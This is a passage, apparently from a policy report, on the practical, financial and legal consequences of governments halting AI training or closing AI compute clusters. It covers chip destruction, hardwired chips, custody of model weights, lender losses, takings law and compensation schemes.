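The world's mining capacity fell by about half between May and early July, then recovered by the end of the year. If total capacity was about the same in January as in April, a little under half of China's capacity stayed or came back. The rest moved abroad, was sold for parts or sat idle while miners elsewhere installed new machines, but the shares aren't enough to work out how much capacity fell into each group.

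China's measured share of zero in August was probably wrong. Cambridge located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to mining pools, which are groups of miners that share their earnings. China's measured share rose back to 22 percent in September, and the Cambridge researchers concluded that some miners had kept working in China while using foreign addresses to hide their location. In November 2025, Reuters reported an estimate that China still had about 14 percent of the world's mining capacity.

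An AI cluster is harder to move than a cryptocurrency mine. A mining machine draws about 3 kilowatts, needs only a fan and a slow internet connection, and works just as well alone. An AI rack draws more than 30 times as much power and needs liquid cooling, and large training runs need thousands of chips connected by fast links. But a single rack would break the draft treaty's limits, and smugglers could move the chips without the rack.

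China acted alone when it banned cryptocurrency mining, and other countries welcomed the machines. It also had no register of serial numbers to check for missing machines. A government closing AI clusters would need to stop owners from moving their chips before telling them to dispose of the hardware, and get the countries most likely to receive the chips to refuse imports. Even with these measures, Krueger's estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of AI chips looks optimistic in light of China's ban.

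### Why growth in computing matters during a halt

While governments decide what to do with the old chips, factories may keep making new ones. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause agreed between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances through its own research and through ideas it picks up from the leader. The speed of its own research grows with the square root of its computing capacity, so quadrupling its chips doubles that speed.

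Gan assumes computing capacity doubles every six months during a pause, even when both countries comply. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. If it starts cheating two years later, it needs only 5.74 months, although neither country's AI has improved in the meantime. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so the agreement needs more monitoring. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

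Gan's equation for the follower also gives a rough comparison of hardware policies. The first row uses Gan's results. The other rows use the same equation and fitted values, but with no growth in the follower's computing capacity.

| Follower's computing capacity | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 12 months | 5.7 months |
| Stays constant | 15 months | 15 months |
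| Halved, then constant | 18 months | 18 months |
| Cut by 90 percent, then constant | 24 months | 24 months |

After two years, stopping growth adds about nine months to the time available. Also destroying 90 percent of the existing chips adds about nine more. Destruction adds relatively little time in the model because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, which doesn't depend on its chips. Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario, and a different split between research and diffusion would change these figures.

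In the model, keeping some chips also helps deter cheating, because a country that discovers cheating can restart development. It couldn't do so quickly if it had destroyed its clusters. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give a cheating country a small advantage if other countries had millions in storage, but a large one if they had none. Storing a reserve under joint guard would preserve the deterrent, although the chips could still be seized.

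Stopping production looks easier than finding every existing chip, because so few factories make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could halt production entirely in the worst case, and that building a secret factory for such chips is infeasible today.

### The hardwired pause

Krueger sets out his hardwired pause in a paper with a team of 26 researchers. Governments would replace existing chips with ones that can only run approved models, and would stop the production of chips that can train models. A thief or smuggler who obtained one of the new chips could use the model on it but not train a better one. Krueger previously favored getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, a blunter plan described in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. The hardwired pause would keep the factories working and let people keep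 using AI.

Most inference chips now on the market or in development don't meet this standard, because a chip built for inference can usually run whatever model its owner loads. It can also do part of the work of training, since much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at a task. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño inference chip in about half the usual time with help from AI, according to *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026). *Exstill* (2026) describes a more restrictive design, which fixes a model's architecture in the silicon but lets the owner load new weights. Under a hardwired pause, such a chip would also need a lock that accepts only approved weights.

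The chip company Taalas has come closest. Its HC1 chip has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, built permanently into the silicon. *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, October 2026) reported that AMD had agreed to buy Taalas and expected to complete the deal in the fourth quarter. The HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user and draws about 200 watts. According to the article *Hardwired*, the chip needs no high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging or liquid cooling, so factories could make such chips without some of the parts that limit production today.

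Comparisons of the HC1's speed vary widely. *Hardwired* reports Taalas's claim of 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, Nexithon Technologies gives a factor of 48 over Nvidia's chips, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives a factor of about ten. All three appear to compare the speed for one user. General-purpose chips serve many users at once, so the figures don't show how many HC1s would replace the campus.

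Size is a bigger problem. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters on an 815-square-millimeter chip, which is nearly as large as a single chip can be. At that density, a model with a trillion parameters would need 125 chips drawing 25 kilowatts. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 60 chips of this size, so each copy of the model would take about two wafers even with no defects. That seems feasible, but nobody has shown that a hardwired model this large works.

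The masks that print a model's weights into silicon are also expensive. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that the masks for a straightforward design of a 120-billion-parameter model would cost at least $6 billion. The paper's alternative stores the weights in the chip's metal wiring, which lets most masks stay the same and cuts the cost 112-fold, to about $54 million. Taalas uses a similar approach, changing only two of about 100 metal layers for each new model, which takes roughly two months, according to *AI baked into silicon*.

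Two months is a long time to wait for new chips if users find a dangerous flaw in an approved model. Operators could add a filter outside the chip, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but they couldn't correct the weights without making new chips. The HC1 accepts adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behavior. Adapters could fix minor faults, but someone could also train one elsewhere to remove safeguards or add skills. A government would have to decide whether to approve each adapter or have the chips made without adapter support.

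Like training bans, hardwired chips would still allow a capable model to help with AI research. To prevent this, the approved models would have to be weak at such work, or someone would have to monitor the requests.

Replacement looks affordable on paper. The campus has about 6 percent of the world's computing capacity, and its servers and networks cost $26 billion. At the same price, replacing the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $420 billion, less than two-thirds of what the largest US technology companies were expected to spend on clusters in 2026. Hardwired chips might cost less, but owners would also lose the remaining value of the old equipment.

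The timing is less favorable, because custom chips normally take years to develop. Even on OpenAI's faster schedule, factories would at first have no approved chips to make. If design and testing took one to two years, and production and installation another year, replacement would take two to three years. Governments would have to monitor or switch off the old chips in the meantime, so a hardwired pause would need most of the draft treaty's inspections from the start.

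Another approach is to control only new chips and let the old ones wear out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that rules needn't cover every chip, because the uncontrolled share would shrink as controlled hardware spreads. This could work for ordinary regulation, but a halt depends on the absolute number of old chips that remain. One percent of today's stock is 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about a month.

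New general-purpose chips could instead require permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a circuit that generates a random number, which an authority signs with a secret key to issue a license. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its hardware and won't work without a valid license. Because each number is new, an owner can't reuse an old license. This would make storing new chips much safer, but owners can't add the circuit to chips they already have.

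### Certified destruction and erased data

Under the draft treaty, a broken or retired chip counts as working until the coalition's technical body certifies its destruction. This stops owners from reporting working chips as scrap and selling them, and stops governments from taking chips off the register just by saying they have thrown them away.

Inspectors could match each chip's serial number to the register, test a random sample to confirm they are genuine, and watch workers shred all the chips. They should keep the chips in sight between the test and the shredder, because that is when they are easiest to swap for fakes. At 100 racks a day, workers could clear the campus's 6,700 racks in 67 days. Cutting the power connectors or removing the network cards would be faster, but a skilled workshop could probably repair the damage.

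Shredding chips doesn't destroy the models that ran on them. A chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, while the weights remain on storage drives. Wiping those drives is a separate job, for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides guidance in Special Publication 800-88. The current version, Revision 2 from September 2025, describes three levels of erasure:

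- **Clear** removes data well enough to defeat ordinary recovery software, for example by overwriting it.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even in a specialized laboratory, but may leave the drive usable.
- **Destroy** makes recovery infeasible and the drive unusable.

Erasing the key to an encrypted drive purges it quickly by making the data unreadable. This works only if the drive encrypted everything from the start and no other copy of the key exists. Revision 2 of the NIST guidance leaves most device-specific instructions to other standards, so a shutdown order would have to specify both a sanitization level and a technical method. The order would also need its own standard for processors, because NIST wrote the guidance to keep data confidential, not to stop chips from computing.

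### Keeping, depositing or deleting model weights

At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which fits on one drive. Officials can verify that a particular drive is empty, but they can't prove that nobody has another copy. Deletion would achieve almost nothing for a model whose weights anyone can download.

If permitted services still use a model, it makes sense to let the owner keep the weights. Keeping them also lets researchers investigate earlier incidents and test safety methods. But existing models can speed up the development of their successors. *AI breakout time* argues that, for this reason, the more capable the models a pause allows, the less time a rogue developer needs to reach dangerous capabilities. A government could let the public use such a model through a monitored service while restricting access to its weights.

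A custodian could hold an encrypted copy of any model that no permitted service needs. The owner, the government and an international body could each hold part of the key, with any two parts enough to decrypt the copy. No party could then restart work alone, and the model would still be recoverable if one part were lost. The owner would still have to erase its other copies, and checkpoints from unfinished training runs would need the same treatment.

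Another way to protect weights is to make them useless on unauthorized hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes encrypted processing, which Nvidia already supports on the H100, and experimental designs that tie a model to the physical fingerprint of one chip. These methods could let a custodian run a model for safety research without giving researchers a copy.

Deleting the weights is best for models too dangerous to run even under guard. If officials later regret the deletion, a developer could train a similar model, but only with suitable chips, the original data and permission to exceed the limit. Deletion would offer little protection if a large cluster stayed intact, because the cluster could repeat a training run like Grok 4's within days.

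### Buildings, waste and money for clearance

The campus's buildings and grid connection will outlast its chips. An ordinary data center is the easiest replacement, since it needs the same floors, cooling, security and fiber-optic cables. But ordinary racks use about a tenth as much power, so filling the site with them would use only around 100 of its 1,400 megawatts. The owner could use some of the remaining capacity for a battery park, storing electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. The site could also house hardwired inference chips, if they become available.

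Conversion also affects verification, because a site that keeps its full power supply and liquid cooling could become a training cluster again as soon as new chips arrive. Removing the cooling equipment would make sense if the site is becoming a warehouse or factory, but would lower the price another data center company would pay.

Clearing the site would produce a large but manageable amount of waste. Nvidia's 72-chip rack weighs about 1.4 metric tons, so the campus has more than 9,000 tons of racks, before counting cables, pumps and batteries. The world produced 62 million tons of electronic waste in 2022, and only 22 percent went to documented recycling, according to the United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor*. Workers could recover copper, aluminum and gold from the racks, but they would have to handle batteries, generator fuel, refrigerants and treated cooling water separately. Recyclers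 would prefer to remove valuable parts before shredding, but each extra step creates a chance to steal a chip, so inspectors should certify that the chips have been destroyed before the other material leaves the site.

An owner that goes bankrupt may leave much of this work undone. A government could require owners to set money aside in advance for clearing the site. Suppose the work costs $200 million and the owner pays into a fund for 15 years, with the balance earning 4 percent a year. The annual payment would be about $10 million, or about 0.1 percent of the $8.5 billion yearly cost of owning and running the campus. But if a shutdown order came after three years, the fund would hold only $31 million.

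A bond would solve this problem. A US coal company must post one before it begins surface mining, so that regulators have money to restore the land if the company doesn't. For the campus, an insurer or bank could guarantee the full $200 million from the first day for an annual fee of 1.5 percent, or $3 million. The guarantee would have to explicitly cover closure by government order, or the insurer might refuse to pay. Operators of existing sites should post bonds before an order is announced, because few insurers would offer them afterward.

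## Settling the losses of owners, lenders and customers

When the hypothetical campus closes, its chips and buildings lose most of their value at once, but the debts that financed them stay the same. Shareholders bear the first losses and lenders bear any beyond the shareholders' stake, though contracts can shift some of the losses to customers or suppliers. Whether the government has to compensate anyone depends mainly on what it does with the property and what it promised beforehand.

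### How a loss passes along the chain

Suppose the campus closes two years after opening. One company owns the chips, another owns the buildings, and an AI developer rents everything. The equipment cost $26 billion and has a book value of $15.6 billion, with three years of its five-year life left. The buildings have a book value of $11 billion. Lenders are owed $10 billion secured by the chips and $8 billion secured by the buildings. The chip owner also owes $4 billion on unsecured bonds, whose holders have no claim on any particular asset.

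The table compares two orders. Under a general closure, the chips sell for $1.3 billion (the resale estimate used earlier) and the buildings for an assumed $3 billion. Under a halt to training, the chips are worth $10.4 billion for inference and the buildings an assumed $9 billion.

| Who | Stake | Loss in a training halt | Loss in a general closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner's shareholders | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
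| Chip owner's bondholders | $4.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Lenders against the chips | $10.0 billion | None | $8.7 billion |
| Building owner's shareholders | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Lenders against the buildings | $8.0 billion | None | $5.0 billion |
| Total | $26.6 billion | $7.2 billion | $22.3 billion |

The secured lenders lose nothing in the training halt and $13.7 billion in the general closure. This matters to the wider financial system because many lenders have borrowed the money they lend. The chip loan, for example, might come from a private credit fund, which lends investors' money directly to companies. If the fund raised $5 billion from pension funds and life insurers and borrowed $5 billion from a bank, the $8.7 billion loss on the loan would wipe out the investors' stake and cost the bank $3.7 billion.

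The developer's contract could shift the loss from the owners and lenders to the developer. If the developer has to pay $8.5 billion a year for the remaining three years, those payments are worth about $22 billion today at a 7 percent discount rate, enough to cover almost the entire loss from a general closure. But a developer that rents several closed sites would probably go bankrupt, and much of the loss would return to the owners and lenders.

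Suppliers also lose money when chip owners cancel orders. Suppose an owner cancels a $5 billion order for new chips. The chip designer keeps a $1 billion deposit, but it has already spent $2 billion on wafers and memory that it can resell for only $0.5 billion. It loses $0.5 billion plus the profit it expected, and then cuts its own orders.

### How exposed the chain is in 2026

Estimates of the industry's debts and commitments vary widely because they count different things. Three of the figures below come from the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The fourth is from the same report, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026), and the last is from the Bank of England, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England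 Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Debt tied to advanced computing | Over $680 billion | Public deals and securities sold to large institutions |
| Debt of seven technology companies | Over $800 billion | Debt on their balance sheets |
| Exposure of the largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion | Technology companies, developers, private credit and some utilities |
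| Other commitments of seven technology companies | $3 trillion | Leases, contracts and guarantees |
| Hyperscalers' potential exposure | Just over $4 trillion | Debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some debts two or three times. The first amount excludes one class of private placements, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains, so it could miss some of the lending that regulators find hardest to see.

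Customers have made the largest commitments. In a securities filing on November 2, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Other companies count on this money and may have borrowed against it. They would lose the income if a shutdown excused Anthropic from paying; otherwise, Anthropic would owe money for computing it could not use.

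The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion in bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of the world's investment-grade issuance. Pension funds and insurers are major buyers of such bonds. Hyperscalers can repay their bonds from other earnings, so a shutdown would endanger these bonds much less than a neocloud's.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, have followed the shift to borrowing. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate in *Financing the AI boom*, but noted that share prices had risen far more than prices in the debt market. In October, Eren (2026) described a rising share of long-term debt and complex arrangements that keep obligations off balance sheets in *Building AI on credit*.

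Much of the investment may fail even without a shutdown. Gartner (2026) estimated in October that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be open to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that the assets could no longer earn back their cost and their owners would have to write them down. According to *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026), data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return, but Gartner forecasts $3.6 trillion at most.

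That $3.5 trillion is a poor estimate of the losses a halt would cause. About $6 trillion of the spending Gartner forecasts would come after 2026, so an early halt would prevent some of them.

### CoreWeave's fall in October

CoreWeave shows how quickly lenders can lose confidence in a company that borrows to buy chips. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, up from $21.6 billion six months earlier. According to 虎嗅网's *CoreWeave债券收益率逼近15%引发AI算力股大跌，融资扩张模式承压* (2026), a Chinese business report, the June total included $13.6 billion in term loans, $5.1 billion in equipment finance, and $16.6 billion in senior notes and convertible bonds. The company planned to invest $35–39 billion in 2026 but expected revenue of no more than $13.2 billion, so it depended on new loans.

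On October 14, CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5 percent and the yield on its bonds rose above 15 percent. It had issued one of those bonds in June at 9.625 percent. In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, Phillips and Peck (2026) found the immediate cause hard to identify, but they point to fears about refinancing and to higher-than-expected inflation that morning, which briefly pushed the yield on 10-year US government bonds above 5.3 percent. Gartner published its estimate the same day. By October 16, the shares had fallen more than 25 percent in five trading days, according to *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (EconoTimes, 2026).

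CoreWeave's chief executive said its $104.2 billion in customer orders could cover all its debts, but CoreWeave has to build and run the computing capacity before it can collect that money. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, objected that a company borrowing at 9 percent and earning at most 5 percent destroys value however large it becomes. 龙's *CoreWeave暴跌15%，AI算力生意遭遇融资考验* reports both views and adds that the losses spread to the bonds of two related companies, Galaxy Digital and Core Scientific.

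Prices for credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default, give a rough measure of the danger investors saw. If lenders would recover 40 percent after a default, then:

Chance of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5 × yearly price ÷ 0.6)

| Date | Yearly price of insurance | Implied chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | 5.47% | 37% |
| October 12 | 8.81% | 52% |
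| November 5 | 12.68% | 65% |

Sellers of this insurance also charge for bearing risk, so the true expectation was probably lower. About 46 percent of the price rise between June and November came before October 12. Fear of the election results can't explain most of that early rise unless investors anticipated the results weeks ahead.

### The November fall

The first losses after the November 3 election were consistent with investors fearing limits on construction. On November 4, shares in the power company Vistra fell 14 percent and shares in Vertiv, which sells data center equipment, fell 13 percent, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). Amazon, Meta and Google rose, because investors expected them to save money by building less.

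The next day the hyperscalers' shares fell too. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5 percent, an index of chipmakers about 12 percent, and CoreWeave 10 percent. *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, describes fear of stricter regulation and existing doubts about returns. Interest rates are a less likely cause than in October, since the 10-year government yield fell to 4.84 percent, according to KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*.

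The timing roughly limits how much of the fall the election can explain. If the Nasdaq's peak on October 6 is set at 100, the index stood at about 92 on Election Day, rose to 93 and then fell to 88. About two-thirds of the total fall therefore came before anyone knew the results. CoreWeave's shares had lost at least half their value since the peak, and the fall on November 5 was no more than about a ninth of that loss.

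These figures support MacCarthy and Klaus, who blame overinvestment more than regulation, but the figures aren't conclusive. Before the vote, opinion polls may already have led investors to expect limits on data centers. Poor earnings can also make a company more vulnerable to regulation. Suppose a neocloud has assets worth $100 and debts of $70. Either weak revenue or a building ban alone would reduce the assets to $80, which is still enough to repay the lenders. Both together would reduce the assets to $60, and the lenders would lose $10. Removing either cause would have prevented that loss, so it can't be attributed to just one of them.

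The November fall is also weak evidence of what a shutdown would cost, because investors feared pauses in construction. The bank UBS estimated that such pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the US capacity expected to be added in 2028. They could also make existing clusters more valuable, whereas a closure order would make those clusters almost worthless.

### When US law requires payment

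The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Physical seizure almost always counts as a taking, but a rule that limits what owners may do with their property usually doesn't, even if it costs them a lot of money.

For most rules, courts decide whether the government must compensate an owner by weighing three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) added a stricter rule for land: the government generally has to pay if it removes all economic use. But the Court also wrote that owners of movable property should expect that new rules might make it worthless. Chips are movable, so their owner would have a weaker claim than the owner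 of the buildings.

| Order | Likely result | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban large training runs | No payment | *Penn Central*, if the site can still earn money |
| Close the site for a year or two | Probably no payment | A 32-month building moratorium at Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking (2002) |
| Close the site for good | Uncertain, but the government has the better case | A wartime closure of gold mines was not a taking (1958) |
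| Destroy dangerous chips | Uncertain | Virginia could have diseased cedar trees cut down without paying for them (1928) |
| Take custody of the chips or run the site | Payment | Raisins seized under a farm program (2015) and coal mines seized in wartime (1951) |

The gold mine case, *United States v. Central Eureka Mining*, is the closest precedent for shutting down AI clusters. In 1942 the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close to free their workers and equipment for the war effort. The Supreme Court found no taking because the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them. Owners of AI clusters could reply that courts allow the government more in wartime, and that a halt to AI computing might last decades.

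A large loss does not by itself entitle an owner to compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard without paying the owner, who said the land's value would fall about 92 percent, from $800,000 to $60,000. The campus's chips would lose about the same share of their value in a general closure.

Under these precedents, a government that took chips into guarded storage would probably have to pay for them. This gives it an incentive to leave them with the owner under seal, which would be cheaper but less secure. Regular inspections alone probably wouldn't require payment, because the Court has protected reasonable health and safety inspections.

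If a court does order payment, it normally awards the property's market value just before the taking, ignoring any fall caused by the government's plan. Suppose weak revenue had reduced the campus's value from $26.6 billion to $18 billion, and rumors of closure then reduced it to $12 billion. The owner should receive $18 billion. A judge would therefore have to separate the effects of weak revenue and expected closure, which are also hard to separate in the market falls.

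States have similar powers. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* suggests that they could acquire abandoned sites for public use or require bonds to cover the cost of clearing them. It also considers whether special rules for data centers deny their owners equal treatment. Courts would probably reject such a challenge, because the rules need only a rational connection to a legitimate public interest.

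### What contracts say about government orders

Most large contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing. These clauses often list government orders as such events, but many excuse a party only from delivering a service, not from making payments. A cloud company might then be free to stop supplying computing but still owe rent on the building and interest on its loans.

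Equipment leases can be even stricter. Many have a "hell or high water" clause, which requires the customer to keep paying whatever happens to the equipment. If the campus operator leases its chips on these terms, the leasing company has a good claim to payment even though no one is allowed to switch the chips on.

If a contract doesn't mention government orders, general law may apply. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, excuses a seller that can't deliver goods because it is obeying a government order in good faith. A buyer that no longer wants the goods has a harder case, since it can still pay. A ban on training might therefore leave a developer bound to buy chips that it can legally own but no longer needs.

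Ordinary customers would recover little. Cloud contracts usually limit damages to the fees paid over a set period. In a bankruptcy, customers with prepaid credit would be unsecured creditors, behind lenders whose loans are secured by the chips. Insurance would rarely help, because business interruption policies normally require physical damage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most US courts rejected claims from businesses that had closed under government orders but had no physical damage. Insurers would probably lose more on the bonds they own than on these policies.

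### Claims by foreign investors

Foreign investors may also be able to seek compensation under investment treaties, many of which let them take a government to international arbitration if it expropriates their property without payment or treats them unfairly. An American owner couldn't use such a treaty against the United States, but a foreign part-owner of the campus might, depending on its nationality. US trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea allow these claims, while the United States has no such treaty with Japan or the United Arab Emirates. American companies might also have claims against foreign governments that close their clusters.

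Arbitrators often accept general rules that protect the public. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company sought about $970 million after California banned a gasoline additive made with its methanol. The tribunal rejected the claim, reasoning that a nondiscriminatory rule with a public purpose isn't expropriation unless the government had made specific promises to the investor. Countries joining a halt could reduce the remaining risk by waiving such claims against one another in the agreement.

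### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's closure of its nuclear plants shows how a government's specific promises to owners lead to payments. A 2002 law gave each reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce and let owners transfer unused amounts between reactors. In late 2010 parliament increased the allowances by enough to extend the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, parliament withdrew the increases, closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, the last in 2022.

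The operators sued, and in 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. It found no expropriation because the state had not acquired the plants for itself, but it held that two burdens were disproportionate without some remedy. The first was that Vattenfall and RWE could no longer use all of their 2002 allowances in their own reactors. The second was that some operators had invested between October 28, 2010, and March 16, 2011, in reliance on the extension. The court did not require payment for the withdrawn 2010 allowances themselves.

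The same court rejected parliament's first remedy in 2020. The government and operators settled in March 2021, pricing unused electricity at €33.22 per megawatt-hour.

| Company | Unused allowances | Wasted investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | None | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €860 million | €20 million | €880 million |
| EnBW | None | €80 million | €80 million |
| E.ON | None | €42.5 million | €42.5 million |

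The settlement totalled about €2.4 billion. The companies dropped their lawsuits, including an arbitration in which Sweden's Vattenfall had sought about €4.7 billion. Under a separate arrangement, operators had paid about €24 billion into a public fund for nuclear waste in 2017, and in exchange the state took on their disposal costs.

The operators were entitled to money because a law had given them a measurable allowance, or because they had spent money in reliance on a recent change. The campus's owner has neither basis for a claim, and its general hope of training models for years would resemble the lost profits for which Germany did not pay. This would change if a government issued training licenses with a guaranteed term or a tradable allowance of FLOP. Officials who want to be able to order a halt should therefore state in any license that they may withdraw it, and on what terms. A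 contract can have a similar effect in the United States. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking promises to savings banks about how they could count their capital.

### Ways to pay

A government can pay more than the law requires, either to be fair or to protect lenders. The table applies four methods to the general closure.

| Method | Public cost for the campus | Who still loses |
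|---|---|---|
| Full buyout at book value | $22.3 billion after resale | None of the owners or lenders |
| Auction, with unpaid closure a year later | Up to about $7.8 billion | Shareholders, bondholders and some lenders |
| Cover 80 percent of secured lenders' losses | $11 billion | Shareholders, bondholders, and lenders for $2.7 billion |
| Central bank loans | None if borrowers repay | Anyone whose assets have lost their value |

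A full buyout is simple and gives owners little reason to sue or to hide chips. It is also the most expensive option, and book value may be well above what a buyer would have paid before the order.

In an auction for early closure, owners name the payment they would accept, and the government takes the lowest offers first. Germany's first such auction for hard coal plants, in 2020, closed about 4,800 megawatts for an average of roughly €66,000 per megawatt, against a ceiling of €165,000. The ceiling fell in later auctions, and owners who waited too long faced closure without payment. By refusing an offer, the campus's owner would gain about one more year of income, or $7.8 billion in capital charges. The owner should therefore accept any payment above that amount, about $6,300 per H100-equivalent. Officials should rank offers by computing capacity, because ranking them by megawatts would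 favor old, inefficient chips.

Auctions take months, so they don't suit an emergency. A government could stop training immediately and then use an auction to decide which idle sites to retire permanently.

Loss-sharing protects lenders without rescuing shareholders. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, often covered 80 percent of the losses on failed banks' loans. The bank that took over the loans bore the rest, so it still had reason to recover as much as it could.

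### Preventing a credit crisis

A closure could damage companies that would otherwise survive. Loan contracts often treat a default on one debt as a default on others, so a neocloud that misses one payment may have to repay all its loans at once. Lenders who don't know which funds hold bad chip loans may stop lending to all of them. A government could announce compensation terms with the closure order and suspend these linked defaults for, say, 90 days while officials identify the losses.

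Central banks can lend to sound companies and funds that are temporarily short of cash. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve announced programs that could buy up to $750 billion of corporate debt. Lending conditions improved quickly, and the programs never held more than about $14 billion. But companies were expected to return to work after that crisis, while chips that may never run again can't earn the money to repay a loan. US law also bars the Fed from using its emergency powers to lend to insolvent borrowers or to rescue a single company.

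Large banks could probably absorb severe losses on their AI lending alone. A 30 percent loss on their nearly $1 trillion exposure would be about $300 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements after hypothetical losses of about $550 billion. Private credit funds and insurers are harder to assess, and a shutdown would hit them and the stock market at the same time. Supervisors could ask banks now to stress-test for the closure of all large clusters, including the losses banks would take through private credit funds.

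### Do buyouts reward speculation?

Investors who expect a buyout may take risks at public expense. If they buy a bond at 80 cents on the dollar, the price at which CoreWeave's traded in October, and the government repays it in full, they make a 25 percent profit. Lenders who expect a rescue may also lend carelessly. Feeley (2026) predicts in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* that the government will end up holding the risk of private loans secured by chips that quickly lose value.

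This is a good argument against paying face value, but a weaker one against paying anything. Officials could pay the average market price from before the plan became public, leave shareholders with their losses, and refuse claims for equipment ordered after a cut-off date. The German court similarly used dates to limit which investments deserved protection. Officials would need to choose the date carefully, because lenders might withdraw long before any halt if every new bill in Congress could cancel compensation, while a date announced in advance could start a rush to build.

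Owners who receive nothing for chips they can no longer use have a strong incentive to sell them to smugglers. A modest payment for each chip that inspectors certify would make compliance more attractive, and lenders with a claim on the hardware could be paid first.

### Would a freeze protect the largest companies?

Neoclouds would probably fail first in a shutdown, and hyperscalers could buy their permitted sites cheaply. A freeze on new chips would also keep out new competitors. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that existing owners already have a large advantage in the cost of moving data through a chip's memory, which largely determines the cost of inference. A new company that buys chips in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much as an established one running older, paid-off chips. The ratio falls to 1.9 in 2027 and then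 rises to about 3, or above 4 if memory stays scarce. A freeze in 2027 would therefore exclude new companies in the year when their cost disadvantage is smallest.

Some of this concentration is coming even without a halt, as Gartner expects more than 80 percent of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030. Competition between models might survive a halt better than competition between cloud companies. Matsuoka reports that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched or beat leading closed models on some long coding and agent tasks at about one-sixth of the price. Under a training ban, companies could still use such models to compete on price and service, but they couldn't train a much larger model to overtake the leader.

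Governments could limit the advantage by barring the largest companies from buying closed rivals' sites, and by requiring permitted sites to rent capacity to competitors on equal terms. They could also tax the extra profit. If scarcity increased a permitted site's income from $8.5 billion to $10.2 billion a year, a 50 percent tax on the increase would raise $850 million a year. Revenue from thirteen such sites could cover the $11 billion cost of loss-sharing for the campus in about a year. The tax would work only if enough sites stayed open, so it could help pay for a halt to training but not for a general closure.

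## Supporting workers who lose their jobs

A shutdown would also put people out of work. The number of jobs lost depends mainly on what happens to construction, because building a large cluster takes thousands of workers, while running one takes a few hundred. AI researchers are a much smaller group, but they need separate treatment because they could take their knowledge to a country that ignores the halt.

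### Counting the workers

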